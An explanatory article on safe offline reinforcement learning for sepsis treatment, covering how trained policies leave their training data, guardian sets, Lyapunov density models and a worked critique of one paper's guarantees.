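# Measuring whether safe offline reinforcement learning policies leave their training data

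## Offline learning and the states its data cover

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns a high total reward. The program usually learns by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, such as the treatment histories of hospital patients, and does not act in the real environment until training is over. This method suits settings such as medicine and driving, where trial and error would endanger people or cost too much. Its characteristic weakness is that the program's actions may lead to situations that the records hardly contain, where its training gives it little basis for a choice. Safe offline reinforcement learning adds explicit limits on harm. How often a trained program strays from its records is a separate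 question from whether straying has much to do with harm.

### States, actions and a fixed dataset

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained programs to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used 18,923 intensive-care stays from the hospital database MIMIC-III and divided each stay into about 20 four-hour windows. The *state* describes the situation at one step, here with 13 variables that include oxygen saturation, urine output, cumulative fluid input and age. The *action* is what the decision-maker does next, here a volume of intravenous fluid and a maximum dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The *reward* grades the result, here with the reciprocal of the SOFA score, a scale of organ failure from 0 to 24, so that a healthier patient yields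 more reward. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, place these parts inside a Markov decision process. It adds a distribution $d_0(s)$ over start states, dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. One run of a policy from a start state is a rollout, and its length is the horizon $H$. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

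$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

An online learner can collect new experience whenever its policy changes, but an offline learner has only a static dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is whatever chose the recorded actions. In the sepsis data, many clinicians chose them, and nobody wrote down the rule they followed. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the behaviour policy to depend on the whole history of a case, as clinicians' decisions surely do.

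### Where a policy spends its time

Levine and colleagues write $d^\pi(s)$ for a policy's state visitation distribution, which is how often its rollouts pass through state $s$, averaged over time steps. The dataset is a sample from the behaviour policy's distribution, $d^{\pi_\beta}(s)$. Offline learning is hard largely because the two distributions differ. Theorists sometimes summarise the difference in one number. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the single-policy concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If the optimal policy spends 2% of its steps on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 20. If the optimal policy visits a pair that the data could never contain, the coefficient is infinite. The coefficient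 is more useful in proofs than for measurement because nobody knows the optimal policy in advance.

Measuring whether a policy leaves its training data requires labeling individual states. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) say that the problem of out-of-distribution (OOD) states exists when the learned policy can reach a state in the test environment where the density of the dataset is zero. Taken literally, this would make almost every new patient's state OOD, because no two patients share exactly the same measurements. In practice, then, an OOD state is one that the dataset contains rarely or not at all. Researchers identify such states with a detector, a function that scores how unlike the dataset a state is, and a threshold on that score.

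An OOD *action* is one that the behaviour policy rarely or never took in a given state. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* that the state matters. A vasopressor dose that appears thousands of times in the records of patients in shock may never appear for a patient with normal blood pressure. Definitions differ for states that the dataset lacks. Under the threshold rule in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, no action has support in those states, whereas Mao and colleagues define OOD actions only for states that the dataset contains.

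OOD actions also cause problems earlier than OOD states do. Many offline methods learn a Q-function, an estimate of the total reward that follows a given action in a given state, and they update each estimate from the estimate for the next step. The next state comes from the dataset, but the next action comes from the policy being trained. An inflated estimate for an OOD action can therefore spread from step to step, and because the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates, it shifts towards the overestimated ones. Levine and colleagues observe that OOD states do not affect this kind of training, because the method evaluates the policy only at states in the dataset. They arise later, when the policy runs. Methods that train inside a learned simulator are an exception, since simulated rollouts can also reach states outside the data.

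The basic measure follows directly. Run the policy for $T$ steps, count the departures (steps at which it is in an OOD state), and divide:

$$\text{OOD state rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[s_t \text{ is OOD}\right]$$

A policy that spends 3 of 20 windows in OOD states has a rate of 0.15. Over many rollouts of equal length, the average rate estimates how much of $d^\pi$ falls on states that the detector labels OOD.

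### How a policy gets there

The obvious way for a policy to reach a state outside its training data is to take an out-of-distribution (OOD) action, since an action absent from the data may lead to such a state. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three roads. The behaviour policy usually takes the top road, occasionally the bottom one and never the middle one. A simulator fitted to its journeys therefore has no representation of the middle road, and the learned policy cannot estimate that road's value. In the real environment, the learned policy sometimes takes the middle road.

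A rollout can also start outside the training data, as when a hospital admits a kind of patient that its records don't include. *RAD* (2025) creates this situation by training policies for simulated robots on one dataset and starting the test rollouts from states in another, which was recorded from random behaviour. In a harsher test in a maze, the rollouts start in a region missing from the training data.

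Mao and colleagues note that random dynamics can also produce a state outside the dataset, even when the policy takes a familiar action in a familiar state, because the patient may respond in a way that no recorded patient did. Mao and colleagues also cite outside disturbances such as wind or human interference, and Zhou and colleagues add dynamics that change over time.

### Familiar doses, unfamiliar patient

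Yan and colleagues also point out that even in-distribution actions can lead a policy away from the data. An invented example shows that this can happen even when the dynamics are deterministic.

A policy can leave its training data even if each action it takes is common in the data. Suppose clinicians give a large fluid dose at 10% of steps, independently of earlier doses, so that the dose is an in-distribution action at every step. The probability of a large dose at each of the first five steps is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. Among 18,923 patient records, the expected number with this sequence is about 0.2, so most likely there are none. A policy that always chooses the large dose gives this sequence to every patient who reaches the fifth step. If the state includes cumulative fluid, the policy has then left the data.

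When exactly it leaves depends on what else the state records. The figure of 0.2 belongs to five given windows, so the detector must also have access to the time. The 13 variables in the sepsis study include cumulative fluid but not the hours since admission. A detector that sees only the total cannot tell five doses in a row from five spread over the whole stay, and the second pattern is common:

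| Event in the invented records (20 windows per stay) | Expected number in 18,923 stays |
|---|---|
| Large doses in all of the first five windows | 0.2 |
| A run of five large doses, starting in any window | 3 |
| At least five large doses in total, in any order | about 820 |
| At least ten large doses in total, in any order | 0.14 |

A detector that uses only the total would detect the policy leaving its training data at around the tenth dose, about 20 hours later than a detector that also uses time.

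The example also shows that an OOD state can lie inside the support, the region that the behaviour policy reaches with non-zero probability. Clinicians very rarely give five large doses in a row, but an archive of ten million stays would include about 100 patients who received them in the first five windows. If the start states and dynamics stay the same, a policy that takes only supported actions never leaves the support, but it can easily reach states that are missing from a dataset of 18,923 stays.

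Real clinicians consider earlier doses when choosing the next one. If they hold back after several large doses, long runs of large doses are rarer than this calculation suggests, and the fifth dose may be an OOD action as well. Long runs are more common if clinicians keep giving fluid to the sickest patients.

### How errors grow with the horizon

The effect of a departure is easiest to see in imitation learning. Suppose a policy learns to copy the correct action in each recorded state and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those recorded. If its mistakes had no effect on later states, a rollout of $H$ steps would contain about $H\epsilon$ mistakes. But a mistake can lead to an OOD state, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies, and in the worst case the policy errs at every remaining step. A first mistake at step $t$, which has probability at most $\epsilon$, can therefore result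 in up to $H - t + 1$ mistakes, including itself. Summing over all steps bounds the expected number of mistakes by $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$, which grows with the square of the horizon. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the expected number rises from 0.2 to as much as 2.1 for 20 steps, and from 0.4 to as much as 8.2 for 40 steps.

Levine and colleagues state the bound as $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant, and take it from the line of work that includes *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). That paper also presents DAgger, an algorithm that runs the policy, has an expert give the correct action in each state it visits, and trains on those states too. This reduces the bound to $C + H\epsilon$. Offline learning can't use DAgger because it permits no new rollouts. For problems with discounting, the bound on lost value in *On Value Discrepancy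 of Imitation Learning* (2019) contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the effective horizon, this bound is also quadratic in the horizon.

The loss in reward from imitation grows with the square of the horizon only in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. They assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, the loss in reward grows only linearly with the horizon, and not at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not put the imitator further behind the expert. But quadratic growth is unavoidable in general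 for experts who act partly at random, and clinicians who disagree with one another look more like that kind of expert.

Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, as doses are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. The result covers every method that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning, provided that the learned policy is a smooth and deterministic function of the state. It does not hold if the expert's data spread widely enough over the states, because plain imitation then limits the growth of errors. The damage from a first error therefore depends heavily on whether the data cover the states next to the expert's usual path, and not only on the length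 of the rollout.

### Limits on harm

A "mistake" in these arguments is any action that differs from the expert's, whether or not it hurts anyone. To speak of harm one needs a separate number, and the constrained Markov decision process provides it. Beside the reward it has one or more safety costs $c_j(s,a)$, each with a limit $\bar{c}_j$. The learner solves

$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_j}^\pi \le \bar{c}_j \;\text{ for every } j,$$

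where $V_r^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy and $V_{c_j}^\pi$ the expected discounted sum of the $j$-th cost. Yan and colleagues base their costs on two physiological thresholds, an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour.

The constraint holds on average over patients. Suppose it counts unsafe windows, without discounting, and allows an average of one per stay. A policy meets the constraint even if one patient in twenty spends all twenty windows of their stay in an unsafe state, as long as the other patients spend none.

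A state's safety cost is also separate from whether the state departs from the training data. Intensive-care records include many patients with low oxygen, so an unsafe state can be common in the data, and a state absent from the data may still meet both safety thresholds. Yan and colleagues therefore keep their guardian, a detector they build into training, separate from the safety limits.

There are three possible views of what a departure from the training data means. The first is that departures are the danger and training should limit them, because neither the policy nor any model fitted to the data is reliable beyond the data. The second is that some departures are how a policy improves on its data. Levine and colleagues note that a better policy must act differently somewhere, and *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which deals with actions rather than states, sorts OOD actions into beneficial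 and detrimental ones. The third is that researchers should count harm directly, as broken safety limits or injured patients, and treat departures at most as a clue to where harm might occur.

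## The case for keeping a policy inside its data

Researchers who want to limit how far a policy departs from its training data argue that it can be trusted only while it stays among recorded situations, however good its predicted results look. Training a policy for high predicted reward steers it towards the errors of a learned simulator, just as it does towards inflated Q-values. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, call this problem model exploitation.

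Yan and colleagues apply the argument to medicine, warning that generalising beyond clinical expertise can produce harmful recommendations. Clinicians chose the recorded treatments, so a policy that stays close to the records also stays close to accepted practice, without anyone having to write that practice down. The policy can still do better than the clinicians, who often make decisions that are individually safe but aim at short-term goals. It could combine familiar steps into a sequence that serves the patient better over several days.

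*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies conditions on the data under which offline learning yields a safe and nearly optimal policy even from a wrong reward. Roughly, a cautious learner avoids whatever is missing from the data, so if the data contain only acceptable behaviour, staying within the data is enough to keep its behaviour acceptable. The paper suggests deliberately biasing what the data cover. Nobody has biased intensive-care records in this way, and they may include unsafe treatments, so Yan and colleagues add separate safety costs.

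A prediction can be inaccurate even with plenty of data. If the sickest patients get the most vasopressor, a simulator's estimate of the drug's effect may include the effect of the illness, however many such records there are. Kang and colleagues concede that staying in-distribution does not guarantee accuracy, but they adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used.

### Looking more than one step ahead

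One way to keep a policy inside its data is to estimate the density $P(s,a)$ of each state-action pair in the data and allow only actions whose density is at least some threshold $c$. Kang and colleagues show that this can fail, because an action may be common in the data and still lead to a state from which every continuation leaves the data.

In an invented example, a patient in state A can get a large dose of fluid (density 0.30) or a small one (density 0.10). The large dose leads to state B, where the only available treatment has density 0.06 and leads to state C. The only treatment in C has density 0.001 and keeps the patient there. The small dose leads to state D, where the treatment has density 0.08 and keeps the patient in D. With a threshold of 0.05, a rule that looks one step ahead allows both doses in A. If it selects the dose with the higher density, the patient gets the large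 dose and two steps later is in C, where no treatment is allowed.

A Lyapunov density model scores each pair by the least familiar pair that the policy will have to pass through later, assuming the best possible choices from then on. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system stays near a resting point. For dynamics without randomness, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, the score is

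$$G(s_0, a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \dots}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; -\log P(s_t, a_t).$$

A high score means low density somewhere along the way. To compute it, one starts with $G_0(s,a) = -\log P(s,a)$ and repeats the update

$$G_{k+1}(s,a) = \max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} \gamma\, G_k\big(f(s,a), a'\big)\right\}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the updates converge to $G$. The update resembles the one for a Q-function, except that it keeps the worst value along the path where a Q-function adds up rewards. In the example, the threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a score of 3.00, and two updates are enough:

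| Pair | Density | $G_0$ | $G_1$ | $G_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large dose (leads to B) | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.81 | 6.91 |
| A, small dose (leads to D) | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| B (leads to C) | 0.06 | 2.81 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| C (stays in C) | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| D (stays in D) | 0.08 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

The low density in C moves back one step with each update. After the second update, the large dose is over the limit, so only the small dose remains.

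Kang and colleagues prove that the pairs with $G(s,a) \le -\log c$ form a control-invariant set, so a controller that starts inside the set can stay inside forever. The size of the set depends on how the data were produced. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional system that spirals away from the origin unless something pushes it back. When the data come from random pushes centred on zero, the dense region consists mostly of weak pushes, and the system can remain at high density only in a very small area around the origin. When the data come from a noisy controller that already steadies the system, it can remain in most of the dense region. This is encouraging for hospital records, since clinicians also try to bring patients back to a stable condition.

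The proof requires deterministic dynamics. Patients respond differently to the same dose, so no choice of treatment can guarantee that the next state will be covered by the data. A policy can at best limit the probability of leaving its data.

### The guardian set

Yan and colleagues also borrow from control engineering. Penalising out-of-distribution actions does not prevent out-of-distribution states, so they draw a boundary, called the guardian, around the data and limit the probability that a treatment course crosses it.

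The guardian works on state-action pairs. In the sepsis study a pair $x = (s,a)$ has 15 coordinates, 13 for the state and two for the doses. A polynomial $q(x,\theta)$ with adjustable coefficients $\theta$ defines the set of all $x$ with $q(x,\theta) \le 1$. Fitting the guardian means looking for the smallest such set that leaves out at most a share $\alpha_c$ of the $N$ recorded pairs:

$$\min_\theta\; \log\det P^{-1}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[q(x_i,\theta) > 1\right] \le \alpha_c.$$

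$P(\theta)$ is the matrix of the polynomial's coefficients, not a density, and the log-determinant is a proxy for the set's volume. A polynomial of degree two gives an ellipsoid, and higher degrees let the boundary follow the shape of the data more closely. The allowance $\alpha_c$ keeps a few outliers from enlarging the set. The guardian assigns each pair a value $\hat g(s,a)$ of 0 if it lies inside the set and 1 if it lies outside. An outside pair may be an unusual dose for a familiar patient or any dose for an unfamiliar one, so the number of outside pairs can differ from the number of OOD states.

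This fit becomes slow beyond about 50,000 pairs, and the sepsis study trains on roughly 227,000 windows from 60% of its stays. The experiments therefore use a kernel density estimate, which places a smooth bump on every recorded pair and sums them. A binary search finds the density below which a chosen share $\alpha$ of the recorded pairs falls, and the guardian classifies any pair below that density as outside the data.

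In their slides, Yan and colleagues describe learning the OOD region as learning a "probabilistic control-invariant set". But neither the polynomial nor the density threshold uses the dynamics to set its boundary, so the look-ahead has to come from training. State B in the table above would lie inside both boundaries, although its only continuation leads out.

### How the guardian enters training

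To supply it, the study treats leaving the set as a cost, in the same form as the safety costs. The policy must satisfy

$$V_{\hat g}^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, \hat g(s_h, a_h)\right] \le \bar c_{\hat g},$$

where $\bar c_{\hat g}$ is the largest discounted number of outside pairs that the researcher will accept per patient, on average. A dose that is harmless now but leads out of the set later raises this cost, so the policy has a reason to avoid it.

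Only GMB-CPO, the full version of the method, uses the cost in this way. The other guarded methods turn it into a penalty:

| Method | Training without the guardian | What the guardian adds |
|---|---|---|
| GCQL | Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value estimates of actions that the data lack | If the next pair lies outside the set, a large negative number replaces its value estimate |
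| GMB-TRPO | Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which changes the policy in small steps, in a learned simulator | A large negative reward for each outside pair |
| GMB-CPO | Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which adds limits on safety costs, in the same simulator | A further cost, $\hat g$, with its own limit |

A fourth method, GCCQL, adds the guardian to a variant of CQL.

Like other methods that update from recorded transitions, GCQL never trains on OOD states, but its value estimates can still reflect later steps to some extent. If the policy's actions in a recorded state all fall outside the set, the value estimate there collapses, and the estimates for the steps leading to that state fall too. GCQL cannot learn what happens after a patient reaches a state outside the data.

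A limit lets the researcher set the acceptable average beforehand, whereas with a penalty, the number of state-action pairs outside the data depends on how the penalty compares with the reward for leaving the data, and the researcher learns that number only afterwards. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) also build a guardian into training, for a policy that decides when to wean patients off a heart pump. They report a reward 28% above other offline methods and prove performance guarantees under assumptions that they call mild.

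### From a cost limit to a probability

A clinician would rather know the probability that a patient's treatment leaves the data at all than a discounted average. The two are connected by a short argument. The probability of at least one outside pair is at most the expected number of outside pairs. Up to step $H$, each term of the discounted sum carries a weight of at least $\gamma^H$, so dividing the discounted sum by $\gamma^H$ gives at least the plain count. Outside pairs after step $H$ can only add to the cost. Hence

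$$\Pr(\text{any outside pair by step } H) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \hat g(s_h,a_h)\right] \;\le\; \frac{V_{\hat g}^\pi}{\gamma^H}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 20$, $\gamma^H$ is about 0.818. To keep the probability below 5%, the cost limit must therefore be $0.05 \times 0.818$, or about 0.041.

The preprint of the sepsis paper uses the looser limit of 0.05. It argues that if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the outside pairs after step $H$ add enough to the cost to make up for the discount. But a policy may have no outside pairs after step $H$. If 6% of patients leave the set only once, at step 20, the cost is $0.06 \times 0.818 = 0.049$, which meets the limit even though more than 5% of patients have left.

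In other cases the limit is much stricter than it looks. A patient who is outside the data for all 20 windows of a stay adds about 18.2 to the discounted count, so a limit of 0.041 allows only about one such patient in 440. The limit can even rule out the clinicians' own treatment. If the density threshold puts 1% of the recorded pairs outside, that treatment has a discounted count of about 0.18 per stay, more than four times the limit. A policy can avoid the clinicians' unusual doses, but it can't control which patients arrive. If 1% of patients arrive in a state where every dose gives an outside pair, and stay in such states for four windows, they alone bring the count almost to the limit.

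### How many records the guarantee needs

All of this concerns the fitted set, which may itself contain regions without data. The preprint includes a theorem meant to rule this out, but several of its details are wrong. Yan and colleagues published the paper at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. That version may have corrected the errors, and its abstract again claims theoretical guarantees.

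The theorem compares the fitted set with an ideal one, the smallest set that leaves out a share $\alpha$ of the true distribution, where $\alpha$ is less than $\alpha_c$. As printed, it bounds the probability that the fitted set reaches beyond the support by

$$\exp\left(-2N^2(\alpha_c - \alpha)\right).$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent samples can stray from its expected value, and arrives at a different expression:

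$$\exp\left(-2N(\alpha_c - \alpha)^2\right).$$

The printed condition mistakenly squares the number of records instead of the margin $\alpha_c - \alpha$. For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, it requires about 12 records, while the Hoeffding form requires about 15,000. Twelve records are too few to reliably distinguish a set that excludes 1% of all pairs from one that excludes 2%. A random sample of 12 would contain no outside pair 89% of the time in the first case and 78% of the time in the second.

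Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples. The 20 windows of one stay are far from independent, since they share the patient's age and sex, and the cumulative fluid total carries over from window to window. One can fix this by treating each stay as a single sample whose value is the share of its windows that lie outside the set. This reduces the training portion from 227,000 samples to about 11,350. A margin of 0.01 then gives about 90% confidence, and 95% confidence requires a margin of about 0.0115. The bound is slightly less precise, but the argument still holds as long as different stays are independent.

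The step from volume to inclusion is harder to repair. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the ideal set probably leaves out no more than the allowed share of the recorded pairs. The fitted set is the smallest that meets this condition, so its volume is probably no greater than that of the ideal set. The next step in the proof is that the fitted set lies inside the ideal one, but this doesn't follow from its volume. For example, the interval from 5 to 14 is shorter than the interval from 0 to 10 but doesn't lie inside it.

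Even the ideal set may contain regions with no data. The preprint proves that the set lies within the support if the polynomial's degree is high enough, and assumes the researcher has chosen such a degree. Suppose clinicians give some patients a lot of fluid and others a lot of vasopressor, but never much of both. An ellipse drawn around all these records also contains the combination of half the largest dose of each, which no patient received. Held-out records would not reveal the mistake, because none of them falls in the empty region; they can only show that the guardian excludes too many familiar pairs.

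The theorem does not apply to the guardian that produced the sepsis results, because the experiments replace the polynomial with a density threshold. A density threshold can follow an L-shaped cloud of records better than an ellipse can, but how well depends on the width of the bumps.

### From the simulator to the patient

GMB-CPO computes its costs in the learned simulator, so the bound on the probability of leaving the set holds for simulated patients. The preprint argues that the bound should also hold for real patients because the simulator should be accurate inside the set, but it describes this argument as heuristic. The reasoning looks circular because it uses the simulator to show that the policy stays where the simulator is reliable.

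The circularity can be avoided if the simulator is accurate enough inside the set. Suppose that, for every pair in the set, the simulator's probability for any event at the next step is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Simulated and real rollouts can then be paired so that, while both are inside the set, they separate with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. The real probability of leaving within $H$ steps is therefore at most the simulated probability plus $H\epsilon$. With a simulated risk of 5%, 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the real risk could be as high as 25%. To guarantee a real risk of at most 10%, $\epsilon$ must be no more than 0.0025, which is hard to achieve with any model of a patient.

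The preprint also bounds how far the simulator's estimate of total reward or total safety cost can be from the truth. The bound has one term for the simulator's errors up to step $H$ and one for everything afterwards, when the policy may have left the data. The later term is

$$\varepsilon_H = \frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,m}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $m$ is the largest reward or cost in a single step. No discounted total can exceed $m/(1-\gamma)$, so a bound larger than that is empty. For $H = 20$, the choice of $\gamma$ has opposite effects on the two parts of the guarantee:

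| $\gamma$ | Cost limit for a 5% risk of leaving | $\varepsilon_H$ as a multiple of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.041 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 0.018 | 7.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.0061 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.00058 | 0.055 |

A $\gamma$ of 0.80 makes the bound meaningful, but the policy then gives a reward 20 windows away about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so it loses the long-term planning that was supposed to improve on clinicians. A longer horizon also helps, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_H$ takes about 460 steps, or 77 days of four-hour windows, to drop below the largest possible total. A recorded stay ends after 20 windows, so the better remedy is to count nothing after that, which removes $\varepsilon_H$.

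What remains is the simulator's error within the stay. The preprint bounds it for a simulator built from kernel density estimates, although the experiments use a nearest-neighbour model. The bound assumes that the density of the data never falls below a fixed minimum inside the support, so that the data end at a sharp edge. Patients' measurements usually thin out gradually. The bound also contains the factor

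$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N b^{\,2n+k}}},$$

where $b$ is the width of the bumps, $n = 13$ the number of state variables, $k = 2$ the number of doses and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. The exponent is 28, because the estimate covers the current state, the doses and the next state together. If $b$ is half of each variable's typical spread, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $N$ is 227,000, the factor is about 60. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 80 billion recorded windows. This is a worst case, and the variables are related to one another, so real data probably behave as if they had fewer dimensions.

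The final safety theorem applies to a policy trained against safety limits that are stricter than the real ones by a margin. If the margin exceeds these errors combined, the policy meets the real limits with probability at least $1 - 2\beta - 4\delta$, where $\beta$ is the accepted probability of leaving the set. When $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, the probability is at least 70%. If the errors were as large as their bound allows, the required margin would make the stricter limits negative, and no policy could meet them.

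## The case for allowing some departures

A policy can have a low OOD state rate just by imitating the clinicians. If the detector's threshold marks 1% of recorded states as OOD, a policy that copied them perfectly would have a rate of about 1%, and its patients would do no better than before.

Any improvement changes where a policy spends its time. Without discounting, the expected reward per step is

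$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of steps at which the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The rewards are fixed, so only a change in the shares can raise the sum. If the reward depends only on the patient's condition, the policy has to change how often patients are in each state.

A policy can change how much time patients spend in each state without leading them to new states. For example, it might shorten their time in severe shock and lengthen their time in a mild condition that is common in the records. But it might also favour states that clinicians seldom bring about. Suppose that patients have recovered within a day in only 0.5% of recorded windows, and that the detector labels these rare states OOD. If a policy cures patients faster and raises that share to 10%, its OOD state rate rises by 9.5 percentage points.

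Something like this probably happens with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner in the benchmark collection D4RL. Its reward is mostly forward speed, which is also part of its state. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 43.2 for plain imitation on the "medium" dataset, which comes from a partly trained policy. The method in *Beyond Penalization* reaches 67.5 on the same data. To score that much more, the robot has to run considerably faster on average, so it probably spends many steps at speeds that are rare in the dataset.

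### New actions between known states

A policy can also take a new action without entering a new state. Many offline methods are batch-constrained, meaning they keep the policy to state-action pairs like those in the dataset. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024) relaxed this rule in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy may take an action not recorded in the current state if that action leads to a state in the dataset.

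They call a state $s'$ reachable from $s$ if some action leads from $s$ to $s'$ with certainty. The learner estimates $Q(s,s')$, the total reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ and making the best moves after that. In its simplest form the update is

$$Q(s,s') \leftarrow r(s,s') + \gamma \max_{s''} Q(s',s''),$$

where $s''$ must be in the dataset and reachable from $s'$. An inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that connects two given states, then turns the best next state into an action.

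An invented example shows how this joins parts of different recordings. A robot can move right or down in two parallel corridors. The upper one, U1 to U4, is a dead end. The lower one, L1 to L4, ends at a goal worth 10. A gap leads down from U2 to L2. One recording follows the upper corridor and another follows the lower one, but neither includes the move through the gap. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are:

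| Move | In the data? | Value, batch-constrained | Value, state-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 to L4 | yes | 10 | 10 |
| L2 to L3 | yes | 9 | 9 |
| U2 to L2 | no | not considered | 8.1 |
| U2 to U3 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| U1 to U2 | yes | 0 | 7.29 |

A batch-constrained learner can join two recordings only at a state they share, and the two recordings here share none. Starting from U1, it ends up at U4 without reaching the goal. The state-constrained learner goes through the gap and reaches the goal, taking one out-of-distribution (OOD) action but entering no OOD state.

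Hepburn and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the state-constrained policy is never worse than the batch-constrained one. State-constrained learning also needs less data. To guarantee the best policy in a maze with 100 cells and four possible moves in each, a batch-constrained learner needs all 400 state-action pairs, while a state-constrained learner needs only the 100 states.

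The proof assumes that the learner knows which states are reachable. That's easy in a maze, but for a complex robot the learner has to estimate it from the data, and Hepburn and colleagues use learned models for this in their practical algorithm. If such a model wrongly predicts a gap in a solid wall, the robot drives into the wall. In medicine, the definition of reachability itself fails, because no dose leads to any particular state with certainty. The method also doesn't justify entering OOD states, because in the decision process that Hepburn and colleagues analyse, a state outside the dataset leads straight to the end of the episode.

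### Sorting OOD actions by their predicted results

The method in *Beyond Penalization*, called DOSER, allows an OOD action if a learned dynamics model predicts a good result. It first identifies OOD actions by how badly a diffusion model reconstructs them. For each one, the dynamics model predicts the next state, $s'_\pi$. DOSER then samples ten familiar actions for the same state, picks the one with the highest Q-value and predicts its next state too, $s'_{\text{id}}$. The OOD action is beneficial if

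$$\mathcal{E}_s(s'_\pi) \le \tau_s \quad \text{and} \quad V(s'_\pi) \ge V(s'_{\text{id}}),$$

and detrimental otherwise. $\mathcal{E}_s$ is the reconstruction error for states, $\tau_s$ the threshold beyond which a state counts as OOD, and $V$ the estimated value of a state. A beneficial action must therefore lead to a familiar state that is at least as valuable as the one the best familiar action leads to.

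Training pushes the Q-value of a detrimental action towards the lowest possible total reward, which is −366 for HalfCheetah. For a beneficial action, the target is

$$0.9\left[Q(s, a^*_{\text{id}}) + V(s'_\pi) - V(s'_{\text{id}})\right],$$

where $a^*_{\text{id}}$ is the best familiar action. The factor of 0.9 makes this more cautious than the word "bonus" in the paper suggests. If the best familiar action has a Q-value of 50, an OOD action gets a higher target only if its next state is worth at least 5.6 more. With an advantage of 2, its target is 46.8, and the policy still has reason to prefer the familiar action.

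*Beyond Penalization* tracks how DOSER sorts actions during training on three HalfCheetah datasets. Besides the medium data, these are medium-replay, which holds everything recorded while the medium policy was learning, and medium-expert, which adds recordings of an expert. The share of in-distribution actions rises during training on all three:

| Dataset | Share of in-distribution actions | Beneficial against detrimental OOD actions |
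|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | highest | far more beneficial |
| Medium | middle | far more beneficial |
| Medium-expert | lowest | about equal |

The paper's explanation is that the medium-expert data cover a narrow range of actions, so the policy leaves that range more often, and that an expert's behaviour leaves little room for improvement. That is plausible, but the thresholds also differ: the 99th percentile of reconstruction error for the medium and medium-replay data, and the 80th for medium-expert. So, by construction, one in five recorded actions in the medium-expert data counts as OOD, compared with one in a hundred in the other two. The same proportions of recorded states count as OOD, which makes it harder for an OOD action to qualify as beneficial on the medium-expert data.

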